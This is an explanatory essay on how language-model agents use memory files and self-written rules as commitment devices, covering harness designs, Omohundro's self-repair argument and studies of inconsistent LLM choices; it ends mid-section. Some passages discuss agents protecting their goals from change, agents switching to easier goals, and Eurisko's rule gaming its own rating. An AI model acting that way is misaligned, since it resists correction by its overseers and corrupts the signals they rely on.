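# Persistent memory and self-written instructions as commitment devices for language-model agents

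## How language-model agents write instructions for themselves

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as words. The model receives a task, calls a tool such as a command line, file editor or web browser, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops and reports. Many agents also write notes about what happened, what went wrong and what to do next time, which the surrounding software gives back to the model days or weeks later. Most of these notes are descriptions, such as which folder contains the tests or which server needs a password, but some are instructions the agent writes for itself.

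An instruction to one's later self resembles what economists and philosophers call a commitment device, an arrangement that prevents or penalizes later departures from a chosen course. An agent's notes fall somewhere between a diary entry, which hardly commits its writer to anything, and a signed contract, which often does. Where they fall depends a good deal on engineering: where the text is stored, who can edit it, and when the model reads it.

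### What a session leaves behind

A language model's weights are a very long list of numbers set during training, and using the model does not change them. Its context does change. The context is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output, including the developer's opening instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far, and the results of tool calls. Context has a maximum length, and even below that maximum, models recall details less accurately as it fills up. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this effect, known as context rot. Pasting in an agent's whole history would therefore work badly, as well as being expensive.

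The harness is the software that assembles the context, runs the tools and saves the files. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents and adopts the definition of an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest harness in the sample has about a hundred lines of code and keeps no memory between sessions. Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, has about 642,000 lines, a small part of which manages two short files of notes.

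A session is one continuous run of an agent. When the session ends, its context is lost. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, call language models inherently stateless. A model's next output depends on the weights, the context and some randomness in how the software picks each word. Tomorrow's session starts with the same weights and a fresh context, so unless the harness adds something about today, the model starts on the project as if for the first time. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, imagines a debugging assistant that rediscovers the same folders every Monday and then retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

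An agent carries information from one session to the next as stored data, which in practice is mostly text. The starter *AGENTS.md* file for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, includes the line "You wake up fresh each session" and a statement that mental notes do not survive a restart, while files do.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy a repository, the folder that holds a project's code. The agent deletes a subfolder that no code refers to, but the subfolder held test data that a colleague needed, and the user complains. In response to this feedback, the agent restores the data from a backup and adds a line to its memory file: "always ask before deleting files." The memory file is stored text that the agent writes and the harness loads in later sessions.

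When the session ends, the model loses access to the deletion, the complaint and the apology. A week later the user opens a new session with a different request, to free up disk space. Before the model generates any text, the harness copies the memory file from disk into the context, so the context contains both the rule and the request. The agent finds forty gigabytes of old build output. If the rule has its intended effect, the agent asks before it deletes anything.

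A standing instruction is a written rule that applies to all later situations of some kind, not just one task. It is self-written if the agent that wrote it is also the one that will later read it.

In symbols, the second session looks like this:

y = π(x, M)

Here x is the task, M is the memory text that the harness retrieves for it, π is the model with its fixed weights, and y is the model's output. The formula condenses one from *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which joins the task and the retrieved experience into a single input. It implies that if the agent treats the same request differently before and after the incident, and chance does not explain the difference, then the difference came from M. It also implies that M reaches the model only as input text, so the rule about deleting files is a few more words alongside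 the user's request and the rest of the context.

The formula leaves out where M comes from. Du supplies the other half:

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The update U computes the next step's memory from the old memory, the input, the agent's action, the environment's response and any reward signal. Besides appending a line, it may summarize, merge duplicates, settle contradictions or delete entries. In many current agents a language model does a large share of this work, so its outputs shape the memory that shapes its later outputs. Du points out that one bad entry can therefore spoil many later steps.

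*MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an agent can change a lot while its model's weights stay fixed. The agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games and keeps a rulebook in ordinary language about how each game works. It turns the rulebook into code, uses the code to predict what its moves will do, and revises the rules when a prediction fails. With only its external record, rulebook and code changing, the agent cleared every level of all 25 public games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, using 44 percent as many actions as humans took.

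A rulebook of that sort differs from the rule about deleting files in a way that matters for commitment, because the agent can test it. If the agent writes that a box stops at every wall, playing the game can show that this is wrong. "Always ask before deleting files" makes no prediction to test, so someone has to decide whether to keep it.

### Four kinds of text

After the same mishap, the agent could have saved a record, a lesson or a skill instead of a standing instruction. A record would describe what happened: "14 March, deleted the old fixtures folder, user restored it from backup." A lesson would state what the agent learned, for example that a folder no code refers to may still hold data the tests need. A skill is a stored procedure or piece of code, such as a script that moves files to a trash folder instead of erasing them.

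Surveys use terms from psychology for the first three. Du calls records of events episodic memory, abstracted knowledge semantic memory and reusable procedures procedural memory. Standing instructions have no category of their own. Du's example of semantic memory is a note that the user prefers day-month-year dates, and the same category includes a policy that customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify for express replacement. This grouping is reasonable for storage and retrieval, but it obscures a difference that matters for commitment, which is how each kind of text affects a later decision. A record leaves the decision open, and a lesson offers a reason that the agent may weigh against others. A skill makes one course of action easier, but an agent with a trash script can still run the ordinary delete command. Only a standing instruction specifies in advance what the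 agent is to do.

Such a rule is also the kind of text that most easily goes beyond its evidence. Luo and colleagues reserve the top level of their scheme, "experience", for rules that an agent extracts from a whole batch of similar episodes. The coding agent had only one episode, yet its rule covers every file, including the temporary ones the agent had created a minute earlier.

In *Is this machine playing?*, an experiment at MIT, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put coding agents in control of a body on a simulated island for thirty hours, with no assigned task, and wiped the context every hour. Only the files in the agent's workspace lasted: a log of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any scripts the agent had written. The researchers also provided a file, SOUL.md, which described the agent as curious and easily bored. The agents rarely deleted what they had written.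 One recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed anywhere, and found out only later, by trying from higher up, that it could. When the researchers removed a technique from an agent's notes, the agent did worse at the task that needed it, so at least some of the notes helped.

Most of these forms originated in a handful of research systems, which Du reviews. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues in 2023, had an agent critique its own attempt at a task and keep the critique for later tries. Generative Agents, by Park and colleagues in the same year, simulated a town of 25 characters. Each character logged its observations with a time and an importance score, and drew reflections and plans from the log. Voyager played Minecraft and saved each successful routine as runnable code, with a plain-language description so that it could find the routine again. MemGPT adapted an idea from operating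 systems, pairing a small working memory with a large archive. It gave the model commands for writing to the working memory and searching the archive, which let the model control part of its own future context.

### The files in current agents

By 2026, agents usually keep their memory in a folder of plain text files. The most common file holds instructions for a project. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format, which its maintainers describe as a README for agents, covering how to build and test the software and which style to follow. When two such files conflict, the one nearest to the code in question takes precedence, and anything the user types in the chat overrides both. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that its coding agent, Codex, reads these files up to a default limit of 32 kibibytes. Codex also has a separate memory feature, which OpenAI's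 *Memories* describes. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, looks for a file called CLAUDE.md instead and stores the model's notes separately, in what Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* calls auto memory.

Personal assistants add files about the agent's character and its owner. In Hermes, according to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, SOUL.md holds the agent's personality, USER.md holds facts about the user, and MEMORY.md holds what the agent has learned. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists files with the same three names, plus a daily log and a folder of skills. The names don't reliably show who writes each file.

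| Agent and file | Who writes it | When the harness loads it | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, AGENTS.md | The project's developers | Once, at the start of a run | It can draft one on request |
| Codex, memories | A background process | In new sessions, if the user has turned the feature on | Yes, in the background |
| Claude Code, CLAUDE.md | The user | At the start of every session, in full | On request |
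| Claude Code, MEMORY.md | The model | At the start of every session, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes | Yes |
| Hermes, SOUL.md | The user, from a starter file | At the start of every session | Not through its memory tool |
| Hermes, USER.md and MEMORY.md | The agent | As a snapshot at the start of every session | Yes, though the user can require approval |
| OpenClaw, AGENTS.md | The user and the agent | At the start of every session | Yes |
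| OpenClaw, SOUL.md | The user and the agent | At the start of every session | Yes, but it should tell the user |
| OpenClaw, MEMORY.md | The agent | In private sessions with the owner only | Yes |

The loading rules determine where an instruction such as "always ask before deleting files" applies. In group chats, OpenClaw loads AGENTS.md but not MEMORY.md, so a rule saved only in MEMORY.md is missing from the context. In Claude Code, a rule on line 201 of MEMORY.md does not load at the start of a session. Hermes takes its snapshot once per session, so a rule the agent saves mid-session is written to disk immediately but enters the system prompt only in the next session. Until then, the agent still has the conversation in which the rule came up. Nous Research chose this design for cost and speed, since the software can reuse earlier computation when the prompt is unchanged.

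OpenClaw goes furthest in letting the agent write its own instructions. Its starter file directs the agent to put lessons into AGENTS.md, which also holds the owner's operating rules. One of the rules already there, "Don't run destructive commands without asking," is almost the same as the coding agent's own rule. After a month of use, a reader may be unable to tell which lines a person wrote without checking the file's version history. OpenClaw's template for SOUL.md also describes that file as the agent's to evolve, whereas in Hermes the file of the same name belongs to the user.

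Barbaste and colleagues found that these systems now differ mainly in who writes the memory and who reviews it. In Codex, one automated process extracts notes from finished sessions, and a second, isolated process merges them into the store without user approval. The notes are only loosely "self-written", because a different run of the model writes the note than the one that made the mistake. OpenAI advises users to keep any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md or other project documents, rather than relying on memories alone. Google's Gemini CLI has a similar background process for skills, but its proposals wait in an inbox until the user accepts them.

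None of these files forces the agent to comply. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md and auto memory as context, not enforced configuration. It directs users who want to block an action outright to a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point whatever the model does.

### Compaction

A long session can fill the model's context before the work is done. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness has a model summarize the older part of the context and replaces that part with the summary. Seven of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied do this automatically at some threshold. Gemini CLI compacts when the history passes half of the model's limit and keeps the most recent 30 percent word for word. Claude Code waits until the context is nearly full. According to Anthropic, its summaries are meant to preserve design decisions and unsolved bugs and to discard redundant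 tool output. Each time OpenCode compacts, it asks the model to merge new material into the previous summary, so late in a long session the agent may be working from a summary of summaries.

If the user only typed a rule such as "always ask before deleting files" into the conversation, it stays in force after compaction only as long as each summary repeats it, and summaries sometimes omit such rules. If the rule is in the project's main CLAUDE.md, Claude Code rereads the file from disk after compacting and restores the original wording.

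## The argument that an inconsistent agent will repair itself

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), and more briefly in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008), that almost any sufficiently capable artificial agent would rewrite itself to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. It would then protect the revised preferences from change. If the argument applies to language-model agents, they should tend to use their notes to settle on consistent rules and then stick to them.

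### From goals to a utility function

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) defines an intelligent system as anything that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whether it runs on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. One such action is to change its own software, since a faster algorithm helps with everything the system does afterwards. But later versions will make further changes, and if the goal is buried in a complicated program, one of those changes may damage it by accident. The system therefore has a reason to write its goal out explicitly.

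Real goals conflict. A chess robot that should also play checkers has to divide its time between the two, and one way to do that is to put a number on each outcome. Economists call such an assignment of numbers a utility function, U. An agent that also has beliefs, in the form of probabilities P, can score each possible action a by its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s)

The sum runs over the outcomes s that the action might lead to. Economists call an agent rational if it picks the action with the highest score, whether or not its goals are sensible.

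In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms will choose as if it were maximizing expected utility. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro thought it hard to argue that a machine of arbitrary design must obey any set of axioms, so he restated the result in terms of wasted resources. He defined a vulnerability as something that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. He argued that an agent with no vulnerabilities must act as an expected-utility maximizer, and that agents benefit from removing any vulnerabilities they have.

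### A money pump with numbers

The simplest vulnerability is a circular preference. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, strongly enough to pay a dollar for each swap. It starts with A and $100, and a trader offers it one swap after another.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A | $100 |
| 1 | A and $1 | B | $99 |
| 2 | B and $1 | C | $98 |
| 3 | C and $1 | A | $97 |

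Every trade was an improvement by the agent's own preferences, yet the agent now has its original item and three dollars less. If the trader keeps going, the agent runs out of money at the hundredth trade, holding B. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need U(B) > U(A), U(C) > U(B) and U(A) > U(C), which together imply U(A) > U(A).

Philosophers call this a money pump. In the version in *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), the first two trades are free and the agent pays only for the last, which still leaves it poorer. Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, though the axiom that an agent can rank any two options requires a more complicated pump.

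To stop losing money, the agent has to reverse one of its three preferences, and any of them will do. If it comes to prefer C to A, it ranks C first, B second and A third, and stops trading at C with $98. If it reverses the preference between B and C, it stops at B with $99. If it reverses the one between A and B, it refuses the first offer and keeps A and all its money. The pump gives the agent a reason to reverse one of these preferences but doesn't determine which. An agent that chose the third reversal because it loses the least money would be choosing its preferences to suit this particular trader.

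Getting from the lost dollars to a repaired agent takes five premises, which Omohundro does not list separately:

1. Inconsistency is costly to the agent.
2. The agent notices the cost.
3. The agent has something it can edit to remove the inconsistency.
4. The edit takes effect in later choices.
5. The edit lasts.

### Who collects the money?

Many inconsistent agents never meet a trader who knows their preferences and wants their money. Someone with a circular preference among three kinds of apple, for example, is in little danger of being exploited. Omohundro's first answer is that a money pump can work without a trader. In the Singularity Summit talk, a person would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley, and so wastes time and energy driving from one to the next. A coding agent could do something similar by moving a project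 from software library A to library B, then to C, then back to A, paying for computing each time.

Omohundro's second answer is that a self-improving system can search for its weaknesses before they cause harm, whereas evolution fixes only the bugs that something is currently exploiting. His *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) describes a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival, attacked it for hours, and came back every day for a month. Natural selection would have corrected this only if birds had evolved around such bumpers.

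That is a good reason to expect some repairs, but Omohundro says a system will remove its irrationalities only if doing so is not too expensive. Suppose a flaw costs $3 each time it is triggered, and the agent expects that to happen once in a thousand sessions. Over ten thousand sessions, the expected loss is $30. If finding and fixing the flaw costs $50 of computing, a rational agent would leave it alone. The argument is therefore much stronger for frequent, expensive inconsistencies than for rare or minor ones.

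An agent that can look ahead might also avoid the pump without changing its preferences. Suppose it knows that the trader will make the three offers in the table, and will stop if the agent refuses one. It can reason backward from the last offer. If it held C, it would accept A. So accepting C at the second offer would leave it with A in the end, and since it prefers B to A, it would refuse and keep B. Accepting B at the first offer therefore means keeping B, which it prefers to A. It makes one trade, pays one dollar and stops.

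*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) presents a pump that this kind of reasoning cannot stop, because the trader keeps returning even if the agent refuses. The trader visits exactly three times, each time offering the next of the same three items in the circle for a dollar. On the last visit the agent will accept, since it prefers the next item to the one it holds and no more offers follow. On the second visit, accepting will therefore move it two steps around the circle, and refusing will move it one. It prefers the item two steps on to the item one step on, so it accepts. On the first visit, accepting leads all the way around to A, while refusing leads to C. It prefers A to C, so it accepts then too, and ends with A and $97 even though it foresaw every trade.

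A weakness of this backward reasoning is that it assumes the agent would keep trusting its own rationality even at a point it could reach only by acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with a pump in which backward reasoning, at each choice, recommends a move that ends the trading. So foresight alone doesn't protect an agent with circular preferences from exploitation. But these later pumps need a trader who arranges the offers carefully, not just a road between three cities, and most agents will rarely encounter one.

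### Whether the agent notices

A chess program that loses to the same opening trap every day may have no way of detecting the flaw. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, an online essay on Omohundro's paper, raises the more general objection that the self-repair argument assumes an AI that already has a certain level of rationality, and it is not clear that all AIs will reach that level. According to *AI prediction case study 5*, the expected-utility theorem shows that other kinds of agent can lose assets for nothing, but does not directly imply that such an agent will be driven to become an expected-utility maximizer. That seems correct, because the theorem describes what happens to agents with certain preferences, and predicting what they will do next requires some further account of how they work.

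Omohundro's best reply is that only part of the system needs to be rational. If one part can roughly estimate the consequences of its actions and weigh them against its goals, it will try to make the other parts do the same. A language model fits this description fairly well, since it can explain a money pump when asked, even though its own choices may change with the wording of a question.

More often, a language-model agent's difficulty is that it cannot see the evidence. If each of the three library migrations took place in a different session, each session's context contained only one move, which looked like an improvement. Only a record that survives between sessions, such as a dated log of migrations, shows all three together. Memory therefore supports the argument even before the agent writes any rule, because without it the agent may be unable to discover that it has gone in a circle.

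### The missing part

Omohundro's agent repairs itself by changing the numbers in its utility function. This assumes that the utility function is separate from the agent's beliefs and from the machinery that picks actions. The Singularity Summit talk explicitly describes preferences and beliefs as "represented separately" and used in very different ways.

The theorem does not show that an agent has such a part. It shows that a utility function can describe a consistent agent's choices, just as a parabola can describe the path of a thrown ball without being a part of the ball. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in the modern theory, preference is the basic concept and the utility function is "merely derived."

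Omohundro could answer that self-improvement leads to separation but need not start with it. In the AGI-08 talk, he allows that designers may first encode a system's goals implicitly, and argues that the system will then want to make them clear. This is hard for an agent with circular preferences. No utility function fits those preferences, so the agent has to pick one of the possible repairs before it can write one out. It must then make the new ranking govern its choices in place of whatever governed them before.

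That second task is large when the agent is a trained neural network. Training adjusts all of the network's weights together, often many billions of them, and the weights that incline a coding model toward library B also help it spell and read Python. No separate group of weights stores a list of outcomes and their scores. An agent with access to its weights could try to retrain the model, with side effects that are hard to predict, but an agent that runs on a company's hosted model has no access to the weights.

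Such an agent can use ordinary tools to edit text. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) distinguish between an agent modifying its utility function and modifying its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions. A memory file gives a language-model agent some control over its policy.

Omohundro came close to describing this arrangement in his AGI-08 talk. He suggested that a system designed with an aversion to altering its own source code might build "an interpreted layer" on top of its basic layer and make its changes there. In ordinary computing, an interpreter is a program that carries out written instructions according to fixed rules, so a given line means the same operation every time. A language model interprets a line more loosely, as a person would, and produces whatever output its training has made likely.

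### What changes when the agent edits text

If Omohundro's agent replaces its utility function U with U′, it computes every later choice from U′. If a language-model agent replaces its memory text M with M′, its output for a task x goes from π(x, M) to π(x, M′). The model π only reads the memory as input, so replacing the text leaves π unchanged, and π may well produce the same output for both texts.

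A written instruction leaves the model to judge which cases it covers, whereas a utility function scores every outcome, including those nobody thought of when choosing the numbers. If the coding agent writes "stay with library C," it still has to judge whether a security flaw in C justifies a switch, and whether moving to a completely rewritten version of C counts as staying. In Omohundro's agent, every consideration affects the decision through the utility function, but the note about library C shares the context with the user's request, the system prompt and perhaps twenty other notes, which can also influence the decision.

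A more awkward problem is that the network that reads the note is the same one whose choices were circular. If the model's ranking of the three libraries depends on how the question is asked, its reading of the rule may depend on that too. Unlike Omohundro's agent, which replaces its faulty part, the language-model agent only adds a note for the same faulty network to read.

A model that reads its instructions has one advantage over an agent that executes a utility function, in that it can sometimes work out what a badly worded rule was for. An agent with a badly chosen utility function will pursue the wrong goal as hard as it can, which was Omohundro's main worry about chess robots.

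The fourth premise, that the edit takes effect, thus holds almost automatically for the agent Omohundro had in mind, but it is an open question for an agent that writes notes, which may write the rule and carry on as before. The best reply is that developers train language models to follow instructions, and that at least some notes clearly affect what a model does, as the techniques in the island experiment by Cloos and colleagues did. But a technique helps a model do what it is already trying to do, while a rule against switching libraries has to work against an inclination, so the evidence about techniques may not apply to it. An agent with permission to set up a hook can make its rule work more like executed code by having the harness block any command that removes library C, but this works only for conduct that a program can recognize.

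### Why the edit might last

Omohundro supports the fifth premise by arguing that an agent judges a proposed change to its utility function by the function it has now. Suppose an agent has settled on U(C) = 3, U(B) = 2 and U(A) = 1, and considers adopting a function that ranks A highest. Its future self would then trade its way to A, which is worth only 1 by the current function. Keeping the current function is worth 3, so the agent keeps it. The argument depends on the agent using its current function to make this comparison. An agent that scored each future by the function it would have at the time would welcome a function that gave the highest score to everything, and Everitt and colleagues mention the worry that highly intelligent systems may change their goals to something more easily achievable.

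Omohundro also allowed for three exceptions. The first is a contrived utility function that rewards its own replacement. In the second, the function takes up so much storage that the agent deletes portions it never expects to use. Omohundro considered this unlikely, but it is much more plausible with memory files. Claude Code's loading limit gives a model tidying MEMORY.md a reason to cut a rule that has not come up lately, even if it was meant for a rare emergency.

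The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is a commitment. An agent in a conflict might give itself a preference for retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then reveal the change to its opponent. The agent can benefit from this change because it may deter an attack, but only if the opponent can see that the change is real.

A memory file lacks the protection that Omohundro's argument gives to a utility function. When the model considers deleting "stay with library C" in a later session, it decides with the inclinations it had before it wrote the rule, and the rule is at most one of the things it reads first. Text can also be protected by other means. Omohundro expected agents to store spare copies of their utility functions in safe places and to detect tampering with hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. A harness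 can already do both with a memory file.

These measures catch changes from outside but do not help when the agent's own procedure for revising its rules goes wrong. Omohundro recounts such a case from Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat that rated its rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule earned a very high rating by doing nothing except finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of those that had proposed them.

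## How language models' choices are inconsistent

The argument for self-repair starts with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Language models do contradict themselves, but often for simpler reasons, and a written rule would help with some of these more than others.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to choose between software libraries A and B, and it picks A one day and B the next. The cause may be that language models choose words partly at random. A note that says "use A" would probably make the choice consistent, since a model whose choice varies this way has no strong preference for the note to overcome.

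The inconsistency may instead come from the wording or order of the options. A model might pick whichever library the user mentions first, or favor A when told it installs correctly 90 percent of the time but not when told it fails 10 percent of the time. The instruction "Use A" would help here too. A more general rule, such as "use the more reliable library," might not, because the model's judgment of reliability would still depend on the wording.

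A structured cycle is a circular preference, like the one in the money pump, that persists when someone asks the questions many times in different ways. A rule that removes the cycle has to override at least one of the model's usual choices.

Finally, a model may reverse an earlier choice because the rest of its context has changed. For example, its context might contain a long discussion of speed on Monday and a complaint about a security flaw on Thursday. A note recording Monday's choice is a good remedy for this inconsistency, though Thursday's choice may be the better one.

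### Transitivity when choices are partly random

Preferences are transitive if whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Every ranking has this property. But a model may pick A over B only 70 percent of the time, so researchers restate the condition in terms of probabilities.

If a model chooses A over B with probability 0.7 and B over C with probability 0.8, weak stochastic transitivity requires only that it choose A over C with probability at least 0.5. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 0.8, the larger of the first two probabilities. If the model chooses A over C with probability 0.6, its choices meet the weak condition but not the strong one. If that probability is 0.3, they meet neither and form a cycle, since the model usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

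The strong condition follows from a common account of noisy choice, the random utility model. Each item i has a fixed score θᵢ. The chooser adds fresh, independent noise to both scores and picks the higher total. In the Bradley–Terry version, the probabilities are:

P(i, j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both 0.73 and P(A, C) is 0.88. A's lead over C is the sum of the two smaller leads, so noise should reverse that choice less often. If a model regularly fails the strong test, independent noise around one ranking cannot fully explain its choices.

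Some researchers use "random utility" more broadly, for a chooser that draws a whole ranking at random each time and follows it. Such a chooser can produce cycles. If it draws the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in 1785. But a single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so their probabilities can add up to no more than 2. If a model makes each of the three choices 90 percent of the time, the total is 2.7, and no mixture of rankings can account for its choices.

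### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise around one ranking could explain the inconsistencies of seven publicly downloadable models with 7 to 35 billion weights each. In two tasks, the models made judgments of value or taste, choosing which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice or which of two jokes is funnier. In the other two, they answered factual questions about which of two US cities has more people or which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which makes 1,225 pairs. The models judged every pair repeatedly in each order under each of four wordings of the instructions. The items were labeled with randomly assigned letters so that a model's preference for a particular letter would not favor any item.

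The researchers then took the items three at a time and measured how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity. In the example above, a P(A, C) of 0.6 falls short by 0.2. Limited sampling produces some shortfall by chance, so they simulated a thousand data sets from the closest single-ranking model. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task, even when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately. For example, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

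The cycles are real, but the average excess was modest, and most of these models are far from always choosing in circles. Within a fixed wording and order, the excess was typically between 0.01 and 0.09, and it was only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

To find out where the cycles came from, Chawla and colleagues fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five rankings, with some noise and an occasional coin flip. They summarized the result as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally, and about 1.4 if two split it 90 to 10.

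| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

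*The fitting procedure converged poorly for this entry.

A single ranking was enough in eight of the 28 cases. When the researchers hid some pairs and predicted the answers from the rest, the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. The gains were largest on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

They suggest thinking of a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", since it learned from millions of authors who disagreed with one another. If so, the prospects for written rules would be fairly good, because an agent that already switches between consistent rankings might only need a note specifying which one to use. But the factual tasks fit this picture less well. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks more like confusion about Denver than a difference of outlook.

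The mixture model also leaves some cycles unexplained. It needed only one ranking to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas, yet those choices still broke strong transitivity more than noise around one ranking would allow. Because the mixture model doesn't account for wording or order, some of the separate rankings may be responses to different prompts.

### Evidence for a single ranking

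Other experiments have found much more consistent choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and fitted a noisy utility function to the answers. The preferences were highly coherent, and more so in larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. A single utility ranking correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting.

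In *AI Revealed Preferences*, by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), 20 models had to start the task or answer the question they chose, instead of only stating a preference. More capable models again had fewer cycles. Several models strongly favored the option in one position, which may account for some of the cycles.

These findings are compatible with those of Chawla and colleagues, because a single ranking can predict most choices correctly even when the rest form cycles. A test of strong transitivity is designed to find patterns in the choices the ranking gets wrong.

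More seriously, a ranking fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may not hold up when the details change. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the details systematically and found less coherence than earlier work had suggested. It also found that letting a model reason before answering affected coherence more than the model's size did. With reasoning on, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family scored 58 percent for coherence, while the largest scored 41 percent with reasoning off. Among the models that reasoned, coherence didn't reliably increase with size, since the mid-sized one scored 74 percent and the largest 59 percent.

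### Content, labels and irrelevant options

Investment choices make it easier to separate a model's view of the options from its reaction to how they are laid out. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models pairs of portfolios, each described by an expected return and a measure of risk. When one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, every model favored it. After averaging over both orders of presentation to remove position bias, they found that between 86 and 100 percent of the relevant triples were transitive for each model. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lowest, and GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were among the models that scored 100 percent.

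The same models did badly when the two portfolios were identical. On the researchers' index, an unbiased chooser, which would pick each label half the time, scores 1, and one that always picks the same label scores 0. GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000. This bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it can determine which one a model picks when they are nearly equal in value.

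Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was worse than both others. This should not have affected the choice between the other two, but it did in every model. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.50 on this test, which corresponds to a threefold change in the odds. If a model had been choosing one portfolio 60 percent of the time, a change of that size would raise that to 82 percent or lower it to 33 percent.

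Portfolios with two numbers each are easy to rank, which makes transitive choices more likely. An earlier experiment with simple gambles gave a similar result. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3, and only 11 of its 600 statistical tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 came from versions that Meta had tuned for chat or for following instructions, which counts slightly against the hope that instructions will make choices more consistent.

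### The same facts in a different frame

Wording can change a model's choice even when the facts are the same. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in healthcare, finance, careers and law. One version of each scenario gave the chance of success, such as 80 percent, and another gave the equivalent chance of not succeeding, 20 percent. Seven models answered "yes," "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action. Their answers differed between these two versions in 32 percent of cases overall. The rate was 63 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 33 percent for GPT-5 and 23 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

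To measure how much of this variation was random, the researchers asked three of the models the same questions three times in each frame. Answers disagreed 34 percent of the time across frames but only 7 percent between repeats of the same frame. Some repeats disagreed even though the researchers had set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero.

Answers reversed from yes to no in only 0.6 percent of cases. Almost all the changes were into or out of "uncertain," and the most common was from "uncertain" when the prompt stressed success to "no" when it stressed failure. Experiments that force a choice between two options would miss most of these changes, but such a change could easily determine whether an agent about to delete files asks the user or goes ahead.

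### Moral values

The order of the options strongly affects language models' moral choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and physical care for others. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling answers, which removes random variation from the results.

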